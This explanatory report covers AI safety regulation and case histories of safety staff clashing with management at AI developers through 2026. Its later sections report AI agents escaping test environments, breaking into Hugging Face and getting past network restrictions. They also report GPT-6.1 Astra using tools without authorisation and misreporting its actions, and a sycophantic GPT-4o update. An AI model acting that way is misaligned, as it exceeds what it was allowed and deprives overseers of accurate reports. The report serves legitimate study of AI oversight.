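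A researcher cannot enforce any of this herself, but the Commission can demand documents and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would have been about $138 million. A safety manager who asks for more evaluators can at least cite a written duty backed by a large penalty.

American state laws are less specific about who should do what. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The company can comply by writing that the chief executive makes the decisions. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, which gives the agency some information about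 unreleased models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 in most respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original version prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause would have given a safety researcher's finding direct legal force, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

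Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois addresses audits in its frontier AI law, SB 315. Independent experts are well suited to required audits because they can spot a skipped test even though they know less about a model than its developers do.

AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. Another California bill from that year, SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private expert bodies to certify models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would encourage companies to seek certification voluntarily, but it would also give certifiers a reason to be lenient, since a developer could take its business to a less strict one.

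### Public scientists can mostly only advise

Governments have hired or appointed scientists who do not depend on developers for their pay. The EU's scientific panel, made up of up to 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission does not have to agree with an alert, and it decides whether to evaluate the model, require safeguards, or restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

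Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models by agreement with the developers. Both can report their findings to the company and to ministers or officials, but neither can order a change. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, with classified tests developed largely by security agencies.

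The same month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by imposing export controls on them. It lifted the controls after nearly three weeks and reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Export controls are a trade power, and this one does not require the government to follow the advice of public scientists.

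| Body | What it can do | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Alert the AI Office; ask the Commission to demand information | None |
| European Commission | Evaluate models, require safeguards, impose fines | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test by agreement, advise and publish | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test by agreement and advise | None |
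| US Department of Commerce | Control exports | Used in effect in June 2026 |
| California's attorney general | Receive whistleblowers' reports; sue for penalties | None under SB 53 |

The European power comes closest to one that a public scientist could trigger, but it applies to models on the European market. It would be much harder to apply to a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California, which is where OpenAI's agents were working when they attacked Hugging Face.

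### From a voluntary accord to a power to block training

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee could give safety staff someone new to report to at companies that don't already have one. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it for encouraging the use of outside evaluators across the industry. He also argued that voluntary promises protect the public only as long as every company keeps them.

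Congress was by then considering stronger measures. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill would make developers of the most capable models publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

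Anthropic's proposals changed a good deal within six months. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the company called for governments to have authority to block risky models. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, and that no other federal agency could halt one on its own authority.

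Under that draft, independent evaluators would periodically inspect developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators who want to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

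The word "imminent" would have caused scientists the most difficulty. An evaluator might think that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster over the next year, mainly because its successors might inherit a flaw. That may be a very serious risk, but a judge could reasonably conclude that nothing is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The events of June support him, since the draft would have ended the department's ability to take a model offline without a judge.

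On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that go much further. He wants risk assessments and a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build its successor, and he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risks unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The fifth principle would stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

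That last principle would reverse the burden of proof in the October draft. Once a model passed a threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up, instead of the government having to prove that a disaster was close. Uncertainty about the danger would count against release. This would strengthen the position of safety staff, even though none of the five principles gives them a vote. Managers would need the staff's work to get permission, and a regulator could ask for an unfavourable assessment even if managers had overruled it. The principle would also tempt managers to influence assessments while staff were still writing them, a problem that Karnofsky described under Anthropic's old policy.

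The principles leave the hardest choices open. Whoever set the thresholds, decided which improvements in safety match a given gain in capability, and licensed the testers would have much of the real authority. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states mostly free to go further. The October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

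None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A strong bill would therefore need many Republican votes or the signature of Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

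### Do large developers gain from regulation?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats the charge. Sacks also compared approval of models before release to queueing for a driving licence, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

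Fixed safety costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If testing and audits cost each developer a hypothetical $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million would pay 10%. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, found it suspicious that American developers called for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Both accept that the companies' safety concerns are also genuine.

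Defenders of the rules can point out that Anthropic's June framework would exempt small start-ups. Among companies training very large models, it would cover only those with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the new rules, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports, whereas a company mainly seeking legal protection would ask for immunity. An analysis by the California Assembly lists two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of SB 53, and Anthropic as a supporter. If such laws simply served big technology firms, their trade groups should have favored the bill.

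Those replies are more convincing for start-ups than for the rivals that most worry the leading companies. A Chinese developer, or an American one about to pass $500 million, would still face costs that Anthropic can absorb more easily. Amodei's plan also includes tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would help his company commercially whether or not they improved safety. But a rule can benefit Anthropic without being bad for everyone else. When every developer has to wait, each loses fewer customers by waiting, so a company can sincerely want a rule that also protects its profits.

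Other critics think Anthropic's self-interest leads it to support rules that are too weak. In October, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). By 30 November he was much harsher. He liked Amodei's essay, but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of what the essay proposed. He said all of the company's past lobbying was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic's support for SB 53 is a counterexample, although that law cannot stop a release.

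Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue a deeper objection, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval might let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, giving public scientists the power to block would help less than it appears to, because the scientists would often lack solid grounds for using it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reach the opposite conclusion to Amodei's and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, with a temporary pause in advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

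Bullock suggested testing Anthropic's motives by writing the strong bill that Amodei described and seeing whether the company supports it. Trahan may soon offer a similar bill. According to Lau and colleagues, she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

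## Case reports to 2025: disputes between safety staff and management

Before California's protections for safety staff took effect in 2026, researchers in the best-known disputes relied on their reputations, internal review boards and, in one case, the directors' right to dismiss the chief executive.

### A critical paper at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that these models take a lot of energy to train, pick up prejudices from the text they learn from, and produce writing so fluent that readers assume the models understand it. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

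That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She said that if Google refused, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias, and that Google had received it only a day before the publication deadline. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had broken its rules on confidential files. The paper appeared the following month. Both sides' emails became public, so the order of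 events is fairly clear, but the two sides disagree about whether Google objected to the paper's quality or to its message.

Gebru had no say over whether Google used language models, and the dispute was only about whether she could criticise them in public. Hirschman thought that being able to leave strengthens a person's complaint, but it does so only when the company wants that person to stay.

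### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft gave their experts something closer to a veto through a joint deployment safety board, which had to approve new models before release. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

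The chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine caused alarm in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered it months earlier. Nobody knows whether a proper review would have caught the problem or whether the joint board would have approved the test anyway.

Former colleagues also say that Altman misreported what the safety reviewers had decided. In the winter of 2022 he told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model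 to skip the safety board. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the directors (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

If these accounts are right, managers bypassed the joint safety board without openly overruling it. They went ahead before it had decided, or told others that it had agreed or that its review was not needed. A veto is easy to bypass when the person who wants to launch is also the one who reports the board's decision. The false reports would have been much harder to sustain if the board had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors and to the engineers who switched models on.

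### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four included Toner, who researched AI policy, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Sutskever, Toner and Murati had been documenting Altman's conduct. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that he had resisted oversight and that senior staff had raised concerns. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board.

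The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they gave hardly any reasons. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that their brief statement was not enough for a partner that had invested so much, and that he worried employees would leave in large numbers (The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*). After the dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

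The staff letter suggests that giving employees more influence may not lead to more caution. Most of the signatories were not safety researchers, and many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, a sale the crisis endangered. Some probably also thought the directors had behaved recklessly. Even people who distrusted Altman could want him back. Murati testified that he had sown chaos by telling different people opposite things, but she had wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

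In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, and that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not. It also found that the directors who dismissed Altman had acted within their powers, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

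The firm's finding on safety is compatible with the directors' testimony. The directors claimed that they could not rely on Altman for the facts they needed to supervise him, including some about safety reviews. They did not claim that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The episode is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous launch and explained why. It is better evidence that directors who depend on the chief executive for information may have no remedy except to dismiss him, and that they need to prepare the case for dismissal in advance.

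Much of the testimony comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a rival company. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors. Campbell was uneasy about the new directors because she thought they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. The present safety committee got its powers later.

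### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. If the researchers had controlled that share, they could have run large experiments without asking permission.

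Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team who said that it received nothing close to the promised share. Its leaders never controlled that share and had to compete for computing power in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Teams could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, though a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

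Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after Altman's return, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over chips. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the boardroom crisis. Another said it had existed from the start, in which case the crisis cannot be the main explanation.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that future work would put more weight on testing models in development and less on theories about later ones. This could be a sincere disagreement about research, since tests on real models may find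 problems that theory misses, but it does not explain why the team did not receive chips it had been promised.

In a letter to senators that summer, OpenAI said that it still upheld the 20% commitment (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI offered the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described work on the safety of existing products as additional. Counting all safety work towards the 20% therefore stretches the original wording.

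The promise was also hard to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of the total in the fourth year. And the promised 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would become a smaller share as the company grew, falling to 2% if its computing power increased tenfold. Quarterly figures for each team's use of computing power would have let Leike show the shortfall while there was still time to correct it.

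OpenAI dissolved another safety group, the AGI Readiness team, late in 2024. Campbell, a team member, left because she saw no other job where she could do the same work. The Mendocino Voice dates the end of the superalignment team to the same period, but Kahn had already reported it in May.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date and had already invited employees to a launch party. Staff tested the model for catastrophic risks in one week, although some complained. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Washington Post, whose report, carried by the Sun Journal, relied on three anonymous sources.

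A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The team had rehearsed and had lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

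The team had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback made an unfavourable finding easier to act on, since the company could still have launched something on the day. Safety staff are more likely to prevail when management has an acceptable second choice, but the fallback could not help if a rushed test missed the danger.

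OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports low scores in three of the four risk categories and a borderline medium score for persuasion. The framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or below. Even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass. More testing time might not have changed anything, but low scores from a short test are weaker evidence of safety than those from a thorough one. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

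### Testers' doubts and satisfied users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

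OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's mistake in detail. During reinforcement learning, a scoring system combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. This resembles the drift Rasmussen described.

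Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

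Experienced model designers also talked to the model, which OpenAI called a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user test was a poor way to settle the matter, because people often enjoy flattery and a model that flatters them will tend to score well. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and, along with other measures, to judge it. If those ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, they were unlikely to reveal the fault afterwards. The testers had noticed something that was hard to detect in the user data, but they had no measurements to support it.

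The testers also had no power to stop the launch. The decision-makers relied on their own information, like the informed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, and did not recognise that the testers' information was better.

OpenAI could still have had a commercial motive, even though its account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, because satisfied users are good for business and the company was also measuring how much people used the product. Its admission that testers had doubts is credible because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing error. Its explanation that it overrode them because it misread the data deserves more caution, since that is a more forgivable mistake than chasing popularity.

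A good warning is also easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many harmless updates OpenAI would have delayed if it had always heeded testers' unease.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can correct a mistake this way when it controls the model and the old version still works, though users may already have acted on bad advice. It cannot do this after someone has stolen the model's weights.

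OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch. It had previously used its tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when user tests looked good. It said it would also add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

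Under the new rules, a manager can no longer dismiss a tester's doubt just because it lacks a number, which strengthens the testers' case. But OpenAI did not say who decides whether a doubt is strong enough to stop a launch, so the testers may have gained no formal authority.

### When caution prevailed

Management has sometimes delayed a release, citing safety. In 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release in full. The Decoder points out that this brought the company a great deal of attention, and that two students matched the model's performance within months. The decision may have been sincere and still have served as marketing. It probably prevented little harm, because today's free models are far more capable.

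The months before GPT-4's release are a stronger example. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it gave early versions to outside specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Lauren Kahn examined how the model might help a cyberattack on military systems and was surprised by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers told the Financial Times (2023) that its answers became considerably safer during testing. The extra time therefore produced an improvement that outsiders could see, though the testers still disagreed about how safe the model was.

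This caution had limits. Microsoft ran its test in India before OpenAI released GPT-4, and put the model into Bing a month before that release. OpenAI also did not wait a further six months to release GPT-4, although its own safety report recorded that forecasters it had recruited expected such a delay would reduce racing between developers.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei, its chief executive, has since said that he feared starting a race. ChatGPT started one anyway in November 2022, so the delay may have lost Anthropic an early lead without slowing the industry for long. Anthropic was a young company and might also have held back because it was not ready to serve millions of customers. Amodei was himself a former safety researcher and made the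 decision, so nobody had to overrule a reluctant chief executive.

### Disputes that nobody hears about

The way an episode becomes public affects which episodes anyone can study.

| Episode | What the experts could do | What management did | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru's paper, 2020 | Advise and try to publish | Ordered withdrawal or removal of names | Gebru's posts and leaked emails |
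| GPT-4 in India | Approve or refuse | Went ahead without approval | Users' posts, press reports and testimony |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Dismiss him | Returned after a staff revolt | Board's announcement |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Request computing power | Refused many requests | Resignations and anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Test and recommend | Kept the launch date | Anonymous sources |
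| Sycophantic update, 2025 | Advise | Launched, then withdrew it | Users' complaints and OpenAI's account |
| GPT-4's testing, 2022–23 | Test and advise | Allowed months of work | OpenAI's publications and testers |
| First Claude, 2022 | Founders decided | Waited | Anthropic's own statements |

Most of the conflicts became public because someone resigned, leaked, sued or complained. A researcher who persuades her manager to fix a model has no reason to call a journalist. Suppose that safety staff object to 100 launches and management follows their advice in 70 cases. If outsiders hear about 10 of the 30 refusals but only 2 of the 70 agreements, management will appear to have overruled safety staff in 10 cases out of 12, or 83%, when the true figure is 30%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

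Other omissions hide disputes that safety staff lost. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged former staff from criticising it. Some people presumably kept quiet altogether. Companies also readily publicise their own restraint. It is therefore hard to tell even which way the public record is biased overall.

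Case reports can show how safety staff influence decisions or fail to, but they are less useful for estimating how often either happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a company can bypass a review board, or give users' approval more weight than a tester's correct suspicion. But investigators usually look for ignored warnings only after something has gone wrong. Measuring how often testers are right would require recording their doubts before every launch, including the launches that went well.

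## Case reports from 2026: paused training and withheld models

In 2026 frontier developers paused training runs, limited access to new models and cancelled a launch. They announced most of these decisions themselves, and many followed a series of security incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests.

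The table covers the companies' main voluntary decisions. It leaves out the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June, which the US government forced. Companies rarely say which person or body made a decision, and they tend to report the weeks lost or describe the impact in general terms instead of giving the cost in dollars.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Reason or evidence | How long | Cost |
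|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Hold back Claude Mythos; about 40 companies get a preview in April | Anthropic | Model could find thousands of unpatched security flaws | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| August | Pause some frontier training | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | No public figure |
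| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra, but keep advanced cyber functions for testers | OpenAI | Model's skill at cyberattacks | Open-ended | Sales of those functions |
| Late September | Pause training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | OpenAI | An agent got past internet restrictions | Still in force on 28 September | No public figure |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; Saachi Jain gave the reasons | Poor results in two alignment tests | Permanent for this version | October launch |
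| 30 September | Restrict first access to Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Autumn | Move dozens of staff, then over 100 more, to safety and security | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Higher safety standard | Under way in November | Work on new capabilities |
| Disclosed in October | Delay pretraining from November to January | Anthropic; Amodei gave the dates | Higher safety standard; no incident | At least six weeks | Six weeks in a race where leads last months |
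| Announced 30 November | Hold back general release of new frontier models | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until safeguards improve | "Costly delays" |
| Announced 30 November | Wait before new models help build successors | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Risk that AI soon builds AI unaided | 14 days per model | Slower research |

### Models that are good at breaking into computers

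Anthropic decided to restrict access to Mythos before the summer's incidents. It said the model could find thousands of unpatched flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In April it gave around forty companies access, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, but an unauthorised group gained access the same day. This kind of restriction protects the public only if every partner keeps its account secure.

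Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. This is the largest loss anyone has attributed to a decision in the table, although Amodei was defending his company's record at the time. The Next Web's timeline of Anthropic's year was less generous, pointing out that the company called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. Anthropic released it in the same month that it filed confidentially for its share sale. The safeguards may have been ready by then, or the company may have needed a new product to show investors.

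OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It sold the model widely, but the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and at first only a group of testers could use the model for such work, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google gives a specialised model, Flash Cyber, only to vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the best model a business can buy is now deliberately less capable than what the developers have. Google also restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon, as 9to5Google reported, but its reasons are less well documented.

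Three rivals with different owners and governance made much the same choice, and the most likely explanation is something they share. All three had models that could help a criminal attack banks, hospitals and the developers' own customers. The evidence was also unusually easy for an executive to accept. A tester who has found thousands of real flaws can show them to her manager, but the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off in 2025 had no such evidence.

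Restricting a model costs less than withholding it. The developer can still sell the restricted version to large companies, which often pay the most, and it loses few customers to rivals that impose similar limits. The four-month delay of Mythos is therefore better evidence than these cases of how experts fare against strong commercial pressure.

### OpenAI stops training twice

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, watch models more closely and strengthen their alignment training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Astra's pause lasted a little more than two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But it began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep the company's main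 product off the market for long.

The second pause covered more of OpenAI's work. In September an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training, evaluation and any use of outside tools for its most capable systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company also installed monitoring that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. Its August standard was 30 minutes.

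OpenAI has not said who ordered either pause. Both came after something had gone wrong, when experts need much less influence to stop work than they do before an accident. By then, the safety staff no longer had to persuade anyone that a model might escape, and the company was bearing some of the harm itself through bad publicity and official investigations.

The monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August also moved computing power to safety. Managers will find it harder to deny computing power to monitoring than to the superalignment team, because staff are not allowed to continue a run without monitoring. But this computing power is only for monitoring models, and a researcher who wants to run a large experiment of her own still has to ask for chips.

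### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was supposed to finish longer and harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company cancelled the launch, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety, explained why to the Wall Street Journal.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The first tested whether the model did only what the user had authorised. Astra sometimes used outside tools and services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. The second tested whether the model reported its actions accurately, and in some tests it misdescribed what it had done. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how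 it told users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a customer database, and the agent copies the records to an outside website because that is faster. The user can have the copy deleted if the agent reports the copying, but she may never find out if it reports only that the database is tidy.

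GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. If training rewards a model for finishing, stopping to ask permission counts as failure, and the model may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. This is a plausible cause, but OpenAI was still looking for the real one when it cancelled the launch.

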